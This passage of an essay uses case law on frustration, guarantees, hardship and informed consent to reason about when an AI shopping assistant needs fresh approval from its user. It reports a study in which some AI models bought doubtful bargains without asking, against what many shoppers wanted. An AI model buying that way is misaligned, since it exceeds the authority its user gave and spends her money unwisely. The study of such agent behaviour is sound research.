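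In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas cited Seneca when arguing that a change in the people or the business involved can excuse someone for not keeping a promise. The jurist Scipione Gentili (1563–1616) usually gets the credit for the legal maxim that every agreement assumes things stay as they are. None of these writers gives a general way to tell which changes excuse a broken promise and which don't, so the courts had to work that out.

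### The music hall and the coronation

English judges started from a much stricter rule, under which anyone who made an unconditional promise had to keep it or pay damages, even if an accident had made it impossible to keep. Mr Justice Blackburn avoided this rule in *Taylor v Caldwell* (Queen's Bench, 1863). The plaintiffs had hired the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall for four days of concerts in the summer of 1861, at £100 a day. Fire destroyed the hall before the first concert, and they sued the owners for what they had spent on advertising and preparations.

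Blackburn held that the contract contained an unspoken condition. If the hall ceased to exist through nobody's fault, the owners didn't have to supply it and the hirers didn't have to pay. He reasoned that people making such a contract would agree to this condition "if it were brought to their minds". The law already treated some other promises this way. For example, a father who guaranteed that his son would serve a seven-year apprenticeship wasn't liable if the boy died.

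Later judges doubted that anyone could know what the parties would have agreed to. Lord Hailsham wrote of the parties in one case, "I have not the least idea what they would have said". English courts now prefer Lord Radcliffe's 1956 test, under which they decide whether the new circumstances would make performance radically different from what the party undertook. Hailsham's doubt matters much less for an approval. A landlord and a tenant want different things and might never have agreed on a condition, but Ana is one person and the assistant can ask her.

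In *Taylor*, the thing hired no longer existed, but in *Krell v. Henry* (Court of Appeal, 1903), the flat was still there and in perfect order. Edward VII's coronation processions were due to pass along Pall Mall on 26 and 27 June 1902. C. S. Henry saw a notice in Paul Krell's flat there, offering its windows to people who wanted to watch. He discussed the view with the housekeeper and agreed to pay £75 to use the flat on the two days, but not the nights. He paid £25 in advance and owed the other £50 on the 24th. Early that morning, news came that the processions would not take place because the King was seriously ill.

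Henry could still have sat in the flat and looked at the traffic. The two letters that made up the contract didn't mention the coronation at all. Krell's lawyers argued that Henry had bought a chance of seeing the procession, and the risk that went with it. The judges disagreed and held that he didn't owe the £50. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams asked three questions:

1. In all the circumstances, what was the foundation of the contract?
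2. Did something prevent the performance of that contract?
3. Was the event one that the parties could not reasonably have had in mind when they made it?

He answered the first question from the notice and the conversation with the housekeeper. Both sides had assumed when they made the contract that the processions would pass on those days, so he read Henry's unconditional promise to pay as not covering what had happened. Lord Justice Romer agreed "with some doubt", because he wondered whether Henry had taken the risk that they would not.

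"Book the flight" is as unconditional as Henry's promise. If Ana's record didn't include her purpose, the assistant could look for it in the surrounding facts, as Vaughan Williams did. A calendar entry for the conference, or the message in which she first mentioned the trip, would show why she wanted the flight, just as the notice in the window showed why Henry wanted the rooms.

### Why the steamboat was different

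The King's illness also stopped a naval review at Spithead. Hutton had hired a steamboat to take paying passengers to see the review and to cruise round the fleet, and he refused to pay the balance of the hire. In *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton* (1903), the same three judges who had released Henry held Hutton to his contract.

Hutton's contract did mention the review, so an express reference to the purpose can't decide these cases. The judges gave two reasons for holding him to it. The fleet was still at Spithead, and Lord Justice Stirling thought Hutton might have found passengers willing to go round it. Hutton was also running his own commercial venture. The company had merely supplied a boat, and he bore the risk of having too few passengers.

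The second reason needs explaining, since Krell had only supplied a room. Vaughan Williams explained it in *Krell* with the example of a cab hired for £10 to go to Epsom on Derby Day. Both sides knew why the price was so high, but the passenger still has to pay if the race doesn't take place, because any other cab would have done as well. Henry, however, had chosen Krell's rooms for their view of the route, and Krell had advertised that view.

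In *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (High Court of Justice, 2019), Mr Justice Marcus Smith suggested another way to see the difference, which is to ask whether anyone would still have a complaint if the price were adjusted to the new conditions. Hutton would have had a cheaper boat and could still have shown people the fleet, but Henry would have had no procession even at a tiny rent. This test works less well for a racegoer who has no wish to be in Epsom at any price. Smith also gives a better explanation for the cab, which is that the driver doesn't care why the passenger is travelling.

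Smith then changed the example so that the passenger is going to see a relative in Epsom and has to pay the race-day price. Cancelling the race does not affect the passenger's purpose. If the relative becomes unavailable, that purpose fails, but the passenger still owes the fare.

Ana's airline is in the cab driver's position. It sells seats to people going to conferences, weddings and funerals, and doesn't know why Ana is flying. Once the assistant has paid, she almost certainly couldn't get her money back by arguing that the conference had moved. The assistant's position is different because she told it why she was going.

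### When the risk belongs to one side

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts sets out the American version of the rule in section 265. A party's remaining duties end if four things are true:

- after the parties make the contract, an event substantially frustrates that party's principal purpose;
- the party isn't at fault;
- the parties contracted on the basic assumption that the event would not happen;
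- neither the wording of the contract nor the circumstances point the other way, for example by placing the risk on that party.

People can settle the last point themselves. A newspaper account in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, describes a man who paid three guineas for three seats to watch the same coronation. His receipt promised "the money to be returned if no procession". (The seller still tried to keep half.)

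When a contract doesn't mention the event, a court may decide that one side took the risk. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (Supreme Court of California, 1944), a car dealer had leased a site on Wilshire Boulevard for five years from September 1941. The lease allowed him to do little there except sell new cars and petrol. On 1 January 1942, the federal government banned new car sales, though within weeks it allowed sales to military and other priority buyers. The landlords offered to lower the rent if necessary and let him use the site for any legitimate business or sublet it. He moved out in March and argued that the government had destroyed the purpose of the lease.

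The dealer lost on two grounds. First, Justice Traynor held that an experienced dealer could have foreseen the restrictions. A law allowing the President to mobilise industry was more than a year old, and the public was rushing to buy cars before they became scarce. Since the lease didn't mention the risk, Traynor inferred that the dealer had accepted it. Second, the site still had value, and the landlords soon found new tenants. Traynor contrasted this with an earlier case in which Prohibition had released the tenant of premises that could be used only as a saloon. In another case, the tenant of a "saloon and cigar store" had to keep paying $650 a month because he could still sell cigars.

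The dispute in *Canary Wharf* involved much more money. The European Medicines Agency had agreed in 2011 to lease offices in London for 25 years. After the Brexit referendum, it told its landlord that it would treat Brexit as ending the lease, and the EU ordered it to move to Amsterdam. The move left it facing payments for two headquarters until 2039. Its London rent and service charges were about €17.7 million in 2017.

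Smith held that the lease would continue. He didn't blame anyone for failing to foresee Brexit, which in 2011 had been only a theoretical possibility, but he thought something might well force the agency to leave over 25 years. The agency had asked for a clause letting it end the lease early. The landlord refused, and the agency signed anyway in return for a better deal on rent. The lease let it sublet the offices or transfer them to someone else. Smith found that the two parties had bargained for different things and did not share a purpose of housing the agency there for 25 years. Covington's *Brexit and Frustration* (2019), a law firm's note on the case, adds that the decision won't settle the question of frustration for every contract affected by Brexit.

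The two courts treated foreseeability differently. Traynor reasoned that if a party could have foreseen an event and the contract didn't deal with it, the party had probably accepted the risk. Smith treated foreseeability as only one factor. Smith's approach seems fairer, because people can foresee far more events than they can cover in a contract.

### Which parts apply to an approval

The table compares Henry's contract with Ana's position after and before the assistant pays.

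| | Henry's flat | Ana's ticket, after payment | Ana's approval, before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the purpose | Both sides | Ana and her assistant, but not the airline | Ana and her assistant |
| Basic assumption | The processions would pass on those days | None about the conference that the airline shares | The conference will be in person |
| Fault | Nobody's | Nobody's | Doesn't matter |
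| Who took the risk of the event | Not Henry | Ana | Nobody yet, since her record says to hold off and ask |
| How much has to fail | Nearly everything | Nearly everything | Enough that she might decide differently |
| Result | He doesn't owe the £50 | She loses the fare | The assistant asks her |

The requirement of a known purpose also applies to approvals, but in a simpler form. A court has to find a purpose that both sides treated as the basis of their bargain, whereas only the principal's purpose counts for an approval. The airline wants to sell a seat and the company behind the assistant may want a commission, but neither interest affects whether Ana still wants to go.

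Basic assumptions also have a counterpart in the premises in her record, which help distinguish changes that defeat the purpose from those that only affect it. If the organisers move the conference to another hall in the same city, Ana can still attend. If they postpone it by three weeks, a ticket for the original dates is as useless as one for a cancelled event. Henry's case was similar because his contract depended on the processions passing on the days he had paid for.

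Ana can also accept a risk in advance. If she said on Monday, "Buy it even if they go online, I can always visit my sister", the assistant should buy the ticket without asking again. Without a statement like that, it should not treat the risk as hers. Traynor could infer consent from silence because an experienced dealer had signed a detailed commercial lease, whereas Ana only typed a sentence or two to an assistant. Since she could have foreseen an online conference, it would have made sense to include that possibility in her record on Monday, but its foreseeability is weak justification for spending $420 on Friday.

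Fault matters much less in deciding whether an assistant should stop than it does in contract law. English courts refuse relief to a party that controlled the event, so that nobody can escape a contract by wrecking its purpose. But if Ana resigns on Thursday and no longer needs the conference, the assistant should still stop and ask, even though the change is entirely her doing, because she was always free to change her mind before the purchase.

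The high threshold in particular should not carry over, because it protects the other party's reliance, and the airline isn't relying on Ana's approval before payment. Krell, who had done nothing wrong, lost £50 he was expecting. Traynor wrote that courts keep the rule for extreme hardship so that businesspeople can rely on their contracts. He feared that if a partial loss of purpose were enough to excuse a tenant, tenants would abandon their leases whenever regulations made business less profitable.

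The results can be harsh. *Canary Wharf* discusses an Austrian who had rented a flat at the English seaside before the First World War. A wartime order barred him from living there, but he still owed the rent because he could sublet the flat or lend it to friends. By that standard, Ana's approval would still hold after the move online, since she could spend a pleasant weekend in the city, but she would soon stop using an assistant that bought her a ticket on those grounds.

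In other settings, people may rely on an approval before anyone has paid. Suppose a company approves an order for steel beams, its purchasing agent tells the supplier to expect the contract, and the supplier starts cutting. If the building project then falls through, the agent should still ask before signing, but the company now has to consider what it owes the supplier. An agent can avoid most of this trouble by not presenting an approval to outsiders as final until it is ready to act.

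### The guarantor's field

In contract law, a smaller change can release someone who has guaranteed another person's bargain. In *Holme v Brunskill* (1878), a landlord let a farm with a flock of sheep, and Brunskill guaranteed that the tenant would return the flock in good condition. The landlord and the tenant later agreed, without asking Brunskill, that the tenant would give up one field in exchange for £10 off the rent. When the tenancy ended, the flock was in a worse state, and the landlord claimed on the guarantee.

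A jury found that losing the field had made no material difference, but a majority of the Court of Appeal still released Brunskill from his guarantee. Lord Justice Cotton said that the two parties ought to consult a guarantor before they change their bargain. If the change is obviously trivial, or can only benefit the guarantor, the guarantee stands. Otherwise the guarantor is "the sole judge" of whether to remain bound, and a court won't inquire into how much the change mattered.

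A guarantee is a closer parallel to consent than frustration is. The guarantor has agreed to back one particular bargain, often for nothing in return, and the people who want to change it could easily ask. In a frustration case, a judge decides for both sides whether the purpose has failed. Cotton's rule leaves the decision to the person whose money is at risk, as Ana's is.

It also gives the assistant a workable way to sort changes. If the same seat on the same flight drops to $390, Ana can only benefit, so the assistant can buy it. If the airline renumbers the flight, the change is trivial. The $95 offer from an unknown seller looks beneficial but may not be, so the assistant should not decide by itself. Nor should it decide whether the change to the conference is material, even if it thinks Ana would probably enjoy the trip, because she can tell it.

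The comparison is limited because Cotton's rule covers changes that the landlord and the tenant agreed between themselves. If a flood had taken the field, Brunskill would have had a much weaker case. The rule therefore fits most closely when a seller or an agent alters the deal. Only its low threshold applies to outside events such as the organisers' decision.

The rule is also strict enough that lenders try to avoid it. Modern guarantees commonly include a clause in which the guarantor agrees in advance to any later variation. Similarly, if an AI agent asks about every small change, users could look for a setting that approves everything, which would leave them with less protection than a more moderate rule. The exceptions for trivial and purely beneficial changes are therefore worth applying generously.

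### How to describe the purpose

Whether a purpose has failed can depend on how someone describes what happened, as Smith noticed about *Canary Wharf*. One could say that the agency's circumstances had changed because Britain was leaving the EU, which nobody expected in 2011, or because the agency had to leave its offices against its will, which was quite likely to happen at some point in 25 years.

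Ana's purpose can be put in several ways:

| Description | After the conference moves online |
|---|---|
| To attend the conference in person | Failed |
| To hear the talks | She can do this at home, without a ticket |
| To meet people in her field | Mostly failed, unless some of them are travelling anyway |
| To visit the city | Unaffected |

An agent can justify relying on almost any approval by describing its purpose vaguely, but a very narrow description will make the agent stop too often, for example when a single session has moved online. The assistant should therefore use Ana's own words, which are in the record she corrected. If it doesn't have her words and the answer depends on which description it picks, it should ask her, because it doesn't know her purpose well enough to decide.

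The assistant should also ask when only part of the purpose fails. Hutton had to pay for the boat partly because he could still cruise round the fleet. If the talks move online but a one-day workshop stays in person, Ana might or might not find the workshop worth $420, and the assistant has little information to judge by.

### Should an agent just do as it was told?

A user might object that she gave an instruction, knows her own reasons, and doesn't want software asking whether she has thought it through. *Krell* gives this objection some support. Vaughan Williams imagined the passenger telling the cabman, after the race was called off, "you have nothing to do with the purpose for which I hired the cab". A cabman who then refused to drive would be breaking his contract.

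There are practical reasons to agree with her. An agent may mistake a minor purpose for the main one, or know nothing about the sister. It would have to collect a lot of private information to follow everyone's purposes. A tool that carries out instructions literally is at least predictable.

But the passenger in the example knows that there is no race and wants to go anyway. Suppose instead that the cabman has heard that the race has been cancelled, and his passenger climbs in with field glasses, talking about a horse. A decent cabman would tell him before setting off. He wouldn't be taking over the passenger's purposes, because the passenger could still ask to go to Epsom.

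The objection is right that if Ana replies "buy it anyway", the assistant should buy the ticket without asking for her reasons or raising the same change again. The assistant also shouldn't search for a purpose when none is apparent. Someone who orders a phone charger doesn't have to explain what it is for, and without a known purpose the assistant has nothing to check.

Following an instruction also requires interpreting it. Ana's instruction on Monday was general, and she didn't have an online conference in mind when she typed it. Whether the assistant buys the ticket on Friday or asks her first, it is interpreting her instruction, and agency law would expect it to do so in light of what it has learned since Monday.

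## Has the price changed?

Suppose the conference is still in person on Friday, Ana's leave has come through, her flight still has seats, and only the fare has changed. The airline's fare would be 8% higher than Monday's price at $455 and 45% higher at $610. The unknown seller's $95 fare would be 77% lower.

How much a price must change to matter depends on what the change would lead to. A court may hold a company to a contract even after its costs have doubled, but a European shopper's approval of an online payment becomes invalid if the amount changes by even a cent.

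### When a higher cost ends a contract

American courts sometimes release a party from a contract because of *impracticability*, meaning it could still keep its promise, but only at an excessive and unreasonable cost.

In 1911, contractors who were building a bridge across a ravine in South Pasadena agreed to take all the earth and gravel they needed from one company's land, mostly at five cents a cubic yard. They took 50,131 yards, got another 50,869 elsewhere, and the company sued. Its land held plenty more gravel, but below the water level. To use it, the contractors would have had to bring in a steam dredger and then dry the gravel, at ten or twelve times the usual cost per yard. Sloss (1916), in *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard*, held for the California Supreme Court that this was practically the same as having no gravel at all. He added that the contractors would have had no excuse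 if the work had merely cost more than they expected, or even lost them money. (Strictly speaking, nothing had changed, because the water had been there all along. Both sides had assumed that there was enough usable gravel.)

In a case about the Suez Canal, a 14% increase was far too small to justify extra payment. In October 1956 a shipping company agreed to carry wheat from the US Gulf coast to Iran for $305,842.92. Egypt closed the canal while the ship was at sea, so it went around the Cape of Good Hope, which added about 3,000 miles to a 10,000-mile voyage. The company asked the US government for another $43,972, but Wright (1966) rejected the claim in *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States*. The longer route didn't harm the wheat, the ship was fit for the voyage, and a shipowner was in the best position to insure against a war. The company had also signed during the Suez crisis,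 so it had presumably accepted some abnormal risk.

UNIDROIT (1994), an intergovernmental institute that publishes model rules for international contracts, once suggested a figure between these extremes. Its rule on *hardship* applies when events "fundamentally" alter the balance of a contract by raising the cost of what one party must do or lowering the value of what it gets. The 1994 commentary advised that a change of 50% or more in cost or value was likely to be fundamental. The rule doesn't apply if the disadvantaged party assumed the risk, could control the events, or could have taken them into account when it signed.

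The 2004 edition dropped that guide. Girsberger and Zapolskis (2012), in *Fundamental Alteration of the Contractual Equilibrium under Hardship Exemption*, quote a drafting memorandum in which UNIDROIT's secretariat noted the criticism that 50% was "too low and in any event rather arbitrary". Scholars have since proposed thresholds from 80% to 200%. Actual decisions don't follow any of them:

- Arbitrators have found cost increases of 13%, 30% and 44% insufficient.
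- Two of three arbitrators compensated an Italian builder after the dollar, in which Kuwait was paying him, lost about 35% against the lira.
- Belgium's highest court accepted a 70% rise in the price of steel in 2009.
- A German court refused to excuse a seller of molybdenum after the market price rose by 300%, because that trade is highly speculative.

The CISG Advisory Council (2020), a group of scholars who interpret the UN convention on international sales, reports that most decisions under the convention found even a 100% change insufficient. The factors it recommends considering include who took the risk, how speculative the deal was and how much the market had moved before. Past price movements are useful for Ana's flight too. Air fares change often, so anyone who approves one on Monday can expect it to be a little different by Friday.

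French law sets no figure either. CMS's *L’imprévision en droit immobilier après la réforme du droit des obligations* explains that France's civil courts had refused since the nineteenth century to rewrite contracts when circumstances changed. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, in force since October 2016, a party may now ask to renegotiate if an unforeseeable change makes performance "excessively onerous" (French Business Law's translation) and it had not agreed to bear that risk. It must keep performing in the meantime. If the talks fail, a judge can revise or end the contract.

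Under the hardship rule in UNIDROIT's *Chapter 6* (2010 edition), a party also starts by asking to renegotiate, but it normally has to keep performing in the meantime. Ana's assistant should instead hold off while it asks, because she doesn't yet owe the airline anything.

### Smaller changes that call for a new decision

Consumer law reacts to much smaller changes. The table sets five consumer rules below the contract rules.

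| Rule | How far the price or cost has to move | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| *Mineral Park* | Ten or twelve times the usual cost was enough | The contractors didn't have to take the rest |
| *Transatlantic* | 14% of the contract price was not enough | The company bore the extra cost |
| UNIDROIT hardship | 50% as a guide in 1994, no figure since 2004 | Renegotiation, then possibly a court |
| French Civil Code, article 1195 | Until performance is "excessively onerous" | Renegotiation, then possibly a court |
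| EU payment authentication | Any change in the amount or the payee | The payer's authentication code is no longer valid |
| EU refund right | Beyond what the payer could reasonably have expected | The payer can claim a refund within eight weeks |
| US Regulation E, recurring bank payments | Any change from the last payment or the authorised amount | Written notice at least ten days before the payment |
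| US Regulation Z, mortgages | More than ⅛ of a percentage point in the annual percentage rate (¼ for irregular loans) | A corrected disclosure and a new wait of three business days |
| Washington State, car repairs | More than 10% above the written estimate, before sales tax | The garage needs the customer's authorisation |

The two EU rules cover different situations. When someone pays online, the bank has to show her the amount and the payee, and the code generated by her approval works only for that amount and payee. AP2's closed mandates similarly tie an approval to one exact checkout. The refund right covers payments that the payee initiates and for which the customer didn't agree to an exact amount in advance, such as a car-hire company's later charge for damage. Whether she could have expected the charge depends on her past spending, the terms of her contract and the circumstances.

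Under Regulation E, a customer gets notice when the amount of a payment changes, but she doesn't have to consent again. She can tell her bank to stop the payment, and if she does nothing, it goes through. She can also choose to get notice only of payments that fall outside a certain range or differ from the last one by more than an agreed amount.

The second option can miss a large rise that happens in small steps. Suppose Ana's monthly train pass costs $80, its price rises by 5% every month, and she has asked to hear only about jumps of more than $8. By the twelfth payment the pass costs about $137, but she has received no notice because no single increase has reached $8. An agent that makes repeated payments should therefore compare each price with the one the user originally approved as well as with the last one.

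Regulation Z shows why a percentage can mislead. On a $300,000 thirty-year loan, raising the rate from 6% to 6.125% adds about $24 a month, or $8,700 in all. Similarly, an increase of about 8% adds $35 to Ana's flight but $35,000 to a $420,000 house. An agent should therefore look at the amount of money as well as the percentage. It should also look at the direction of the change. If the mortgage rate falls because the borrower's charges have fallen, the lender usually doesn't have to start a new waiting period. Likewise, a guarantor stays bound after a change that can only benefit him.

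### Why the thresholds are so far apart

Even the $610 fare would probably not meet the contract standards for changed circumstances, but it plainly calls for a new decision under the consumer standards. Contracts are hard to escape because people rely on them, but there are other good reasons for the difference.

A fixed price is partly a form of insurance. The shipping company was paid $305,842.92 to make the voyage and to bear the risk that it would cost more. If the company could have passed on every increase, the government would have paid for a fixed price without getting one. UNIDROIT gives a smaller example, in which a carrier asks for 5% more because fuel has become expensive and doesn't get it. But nobody has paid Ana to accept the risk of a higher fare.

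The contract cases also concern a party whose costs rose after it had agreed to a price. The airline has not yet agreed to sell Ana anything. The higher fare of $455 is a new offer, which she is as free to refuse as the first. If the assistant had bought the ticket on Monday and fuel prices had doubled on Tuesday, the airline would have been the one asking for relief, and any judge who followed *Transatlantic* would very likely have refused it.

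Mistakes also do much less harm in consumer law. Critics could reasonably call UNIDROIT's 50% arbitrary, because a badly chosen figure might lose someone a valuable contract. Washington's 10% is arbitrary too, but if it is a little too low, the result is an unnecessary phone call. A developer choosing a default for an AI agent is in a position closer to Washington's. The default doesn't have to be exactly right, as long as the user can change it and crossing it only leads the agent to ask a question.

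### What models do with a price limit

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), an October study from ZOZO Research in Tokyo, tested how AI models respond to prices when they can buy without asking. The researchers started from a case in which everything favoured the purchase: the product suited the shopper, the description answered her main concern, she could return it, the price was normal and it was in stock. They then changed one detail, or occasionally two, at a time. Each model saw a short card with these details, including how the price compared with the shopper's stated limit.

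Sixteen models received instructions that varied across five levels of freedom. The strictest told the agent to buy only if it was confident and to ask otherwise. The loosest told it to buy the best match and not bother checking.

Under the three looser instructions, the models went ahead with the purchase in 91% to 99% of cases, whether the price was 12% or 90% of the limit. Only the stricter instructions made them more careful near the limit. Under the second-strictest, for example, they went ahead with 72% of clothing purchases when the price was 12% of the limit and 49% when it was 90%. When the price was 1.2 times the limit, the models almost never bought (0.4% of cases), and even those that bought most freely below the limit stopped.

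The models generally stopped when the price exceeded a stated ceiling, but below it the price had little effect on their decisions. If Ana sets a generous ceiling of $700 to avoid being bothered, she shouldn't expect the assistant to hesitate at $690. The study also didn't test prices just above the limit. Her $610 fare is 1.27 times her $480 ceiling, well within the range where the models refused, but they might have responded differently at $485. Ordinary code can enforce a ceiling exactly, so this check doesn't need to depend on the model.

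Fifteen people judged 270 cases from the same study, covering clothes and hotel rooms. They imagined being the shopper and chose the most they would let the agent do without checking back. In the most favourable case, they gave 63 judgements:

| Answer | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Buy automatically | 26 |
| Confirm first | 33 |
| Don't buy | 4 |

A majority, 37 of 63, would not let the agent buy automatically, even though nothing was wrong and the price was within the limit. So a price limit isn't by itself permission to buy anything below it. But the annotators were deciding whether an agent could buy a product it had proposed. Ana chose her flight herself and has already agreed to it, so she has less reason to want to be asked again.

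There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. The annotators came from the researchers' own network and were playing shoppers described on a card, with no money at stake. Two of them had co-written the paper and supplied 30% of the judgements, although the result was similar without them (25 of 45 withheld automatic purchase). Agreement between annotators was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was especially low when only the size of the price varied. In those cases, two annotators gave the same answer 39% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random from the three answers.

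Shimizu and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement reflects real differences between people. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted whether that person would allow automatic purchase in other cases with a median accuracy of 79%. This is some evidence that people are consistent, but nobody judged the same case twice, so it is hard to tell how many of the wrong predictions were due to indecision. For the one annotator who judged every case, a model trained on answers about clothes did badly at predicting answers about hotels, and vice versa, so what Ana tolerates when she buys shoes may be a poor guide to what she tolerates when she books flights.

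The study also presented each price once. No shopper had already approved a lower price, so the results don't show whether models detect that a fare has risen since the shopper approved it. Every card stated a limit, so the study also doesn't show what the models would do with a vague approval such as "for $420".

### When the price is suspiciously low

A fall in price is usually good news, but it can also signal a problem with the offer. At $95, the ticket may be for another date, the seller may be a fraud, or someone may have typed the wrong number. Any of these would make one of Ana's premises false.

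Whether a discount has an ordinary explanation matters more than its size. Shimizu and colleagues compared two offers priced at 12% of the shopper's limit. One was an end-of-season clearance from the regular seller, and the other came from a new seller with no ratings who gave no reason for the price. For the unexplained bargain, 24 of the annotators' judgements were "don't buy", 23 were "confirm first" and 15 were "buy automatically". The more careful models refused it under every instruction, while others bought it when the instructions were loose enough. The models almost never asked the shopper first, though many annotators wanted them to.

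The seller accounted for part of this. In a follow-up with an unrated seller and an ordinary price, Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought and the Gemini 2.5 models bought about a quarter of the time. The least careful models still bought at least 93% of the time.

Some made-up numbers show how a discount can change the odds. Say that 1% of unfamiliar ticket sellers are frauds, that 20% of frauds advertise fares this low, and that only 0.1% of honest sellers do. The probability that this seller is a fraud is then

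(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.67

Seeing the price raised the assistant's estimate of the chance of fraud from 1% to two in three. If only the fare were at stake, the offer might still look like a good bet, since a one-in-three chance of saving $325 outweighs a two-in-three chance of losing $95. But Ana could also have her card details stolen, or find out at the airport that she has no seat. An agent that only minimises the expected price would not account for either risk.

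Automated trading can also produce absurd prices without anyone acting dishonestly. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades between customers of Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, a company that traded there automatically. In April 2017, a fault cut off the exchange's trading program from outside market prices, and most offers on the platform disappeared. The platform then wrongly classed some customers who had borrowed to trade as short of collateral, and began closing their positions by buying ether with their bitcoin. Almost all the remaining offers were from B2C2. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the software had too little market data. The customers therefore paid roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04.

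Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had been mistaken and B2C2 knew it or should have known. But nobody at B2C2 had been watching. The majority held that where software follows fixed rules, the court should look at what its programmer knew or believed, from the time of writing the program until the trades. B2C2's programmer hadn't known that anyone would trade at 10 bitcoin by mistake, and he hadn't set the price to exploit such a mistake. The majority therefore held that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. Lord Mance dissented. He thought the court should ask how a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen the trades, and he believed such a trader would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

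Mance's test is the better one for an agent to follow, whether or not it is the better law. The majority was deciding, after the event, who should keep the money. An agent can still avoid the problem, and a price 250 times the normal one is a reason to stop even before it knows whose mistake it is.

The case may also be less helpful to someone who uses an AI agent to look for bargains. B2C2's program couldn't form any view about why the price was so high. A language model might write in its log that a $95 fare is probably a mistake, and then buy the ticket. That log would give the airline evidence that Quoine didn't have. It is unclear whether a court would treat the agent's reasoning as Ana's knowledge, and the trial judge in *Quoine* expressly did not decide how the law should treat more autonomous systems.

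### The three fares

The answers for Ana's flight depend on what she said about the price. The table assumes that nothing else has changed.

| Fare | She said only "for $420" | Her record has a $480 ceiling and names the airline as payee |
|---|---|---|
| $455 from the airline | Her approval probably covers it | Buy |
| $610 from the airline | Ask before paying | Don't buy; ask whether she wants to raise the ceiling |
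| $95 from an unknown seller | Don't buy; show her the offer and the reasons for doubt | The same |

A $35 rise to $455 is ordinary for an air fare, and it would fall within Washington's 10% margin if that applied to flights. The assistant has good grounds to go ahead if Ana has accepted similar increases before, but not if she has mentioned that money is tight this month. Any remaining doubt may still justify a quick question, depending on how easy it is to ask. If she had said "at most $420", the assistant would have to ask even about a $425 fare.

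A price limit is useful because it's fixed. If the assistant decides that $5 over is close enough, Ana no longer knows what her limit is. She can say "about $480" if she wants to leave some room.

The $610 fare is different because an extra $190 could easily change her mind, whether or not she set a ceiling. She might pay it, take a train or skip the conference. The assistant should tell her both prices, because if it only asks "Buy the flight for $610?", she has to remember what the flight cost on Monday. If she set the $480 ceiling and the fare drops to $470 before her approval expires, the assistant can still buy without asking, just as the jeweller's agent can once silver is cheap again.

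The $95 offer is below her ceiling and fails only because the seller isn't the airline. If the airline were selling the seat for $95, the offer would pass every limit she has set. The assistant should then check that the ticket is for the same flight on the same date and look for an explanation, such as an advertised sale. It can buy if it finds one, but otherwise it should ask her first, because the fare might be a mistake that the airline later cancels, leaving her to find a seat at a higher price.

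Ana could cover this by adding a line to her record: "Expected price $420; ask me if it is below $250." The $250 figure can be rough, since it only has to separate a good sale from a price that needs explaining.

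## Are there new risks?

Suppose the fare on Friday is still $420, but the airline has announced that its cabin crew will strike on the day Ana flies. It hasn't cancelled her flight, so the premise in her record that the airline plans to fly that day is still technically true. But the flight is now less likely to go ahead, and Ana would find out only after the assistant had paid.

Airlines regularly cancel flights, and Ana accepted some risk of that on Monday, whether or not she thought about it. The assistant has to judge whether the strike adds enough risk that she should decide again.

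### The risk Nadine Montgomery didn't hear about

The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) is the leading British case on which risks a person should be told about before consenting. Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger, especially around the shoulders. The main danger was shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck after the head comes out. The risk of this was 9–10% for diabetic mothers. In about 0.2% of shoulder dystocia cases, the baby suffers nerve damage that can disable an arm, and in fewer than 0.1%, a trapped umbilical cord causes cerebral palsy or death.

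Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, mentioned none of this. She thought the risk of a grave injury was very small, and expected that most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but hadn't asked about specific risks. During the birth the baby's shoulders stuck, and he was short of oxygen for 12 minutes. He has cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm, both of which a planned caesarean would have prevented.

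The Scottish courts rejected her claim, largely because a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed, writing for the Supreme Court, replaced that test. A doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk, and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if either of these is true:

- a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it;
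- the doctor knows, or reasonably should know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it.

Kerr and Reed accepted that doctors are the experts on how likely an injury is. But whether to mention it depends on more than medicine, because the patient may have her own reasons for accepting or avoiding a risk. Similarly, the assistant may be better than Ana at estimating whether her flight will leave, but she knows better how bad it would be for her to miss the conference.

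Most travellers would want to hear about a strike on the day they fly, so it meets the first limb. The second limb covers risks that matter only to some people. Many passengers would put up with a forecast of fog that could delay the flight by three hours. But if Ana has told the assistant that she is giving a talk that afternoon, it should tell her about the fog, whether or not she asks about the weather. The judges counted Montgomery's anxiety about the birth as a further reason to warn her, even though she hadn't asked about a particular risk.

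### Probability, severity and reversibility

Kerr and Reed judged whether a risk was material by more than its probability. They also considered the kind of harm, its effect on the patient's life, how much the treatment's benefits mattered to her, and the alternatives and their risks. A planned caesarean carried an extremely small risk for Montgomery and almost none for her baby. A fairly small risk can be worth mentioning if the person can easily avoid it.

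The percentage also depends on which event one measures. The lower courts looked at the chance of a grave injury to the baby, which was tiny. The Supreme Court looked at the chance of shoulder dystocia, which is itself an emergency and dangerous for the mother. In Ana's case, suppose the strike has a 60% chance of going ahead. If it does, the airline will cancel a third of its flights, and half of the affected passengers will find another seat in time. Overall, there is a 20% chance that her flight is cancelled and a 10% chance that she misses the conference. A company that wanted fewer abandoned bookings could show her only the 10%. The assistant should give her both figures, since both describe something that would happen to her.

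Multiplying a risk's probability by its severity may not show whether Ana would want to know about it. An even chance of an $8.40 baggage fee and a 1% chance of losing the $420 fare both cost her $4.20 on average. She might not mind the first risk but still want to know about the second, particularly in a month when she couldn't afford to pay the fare twice.

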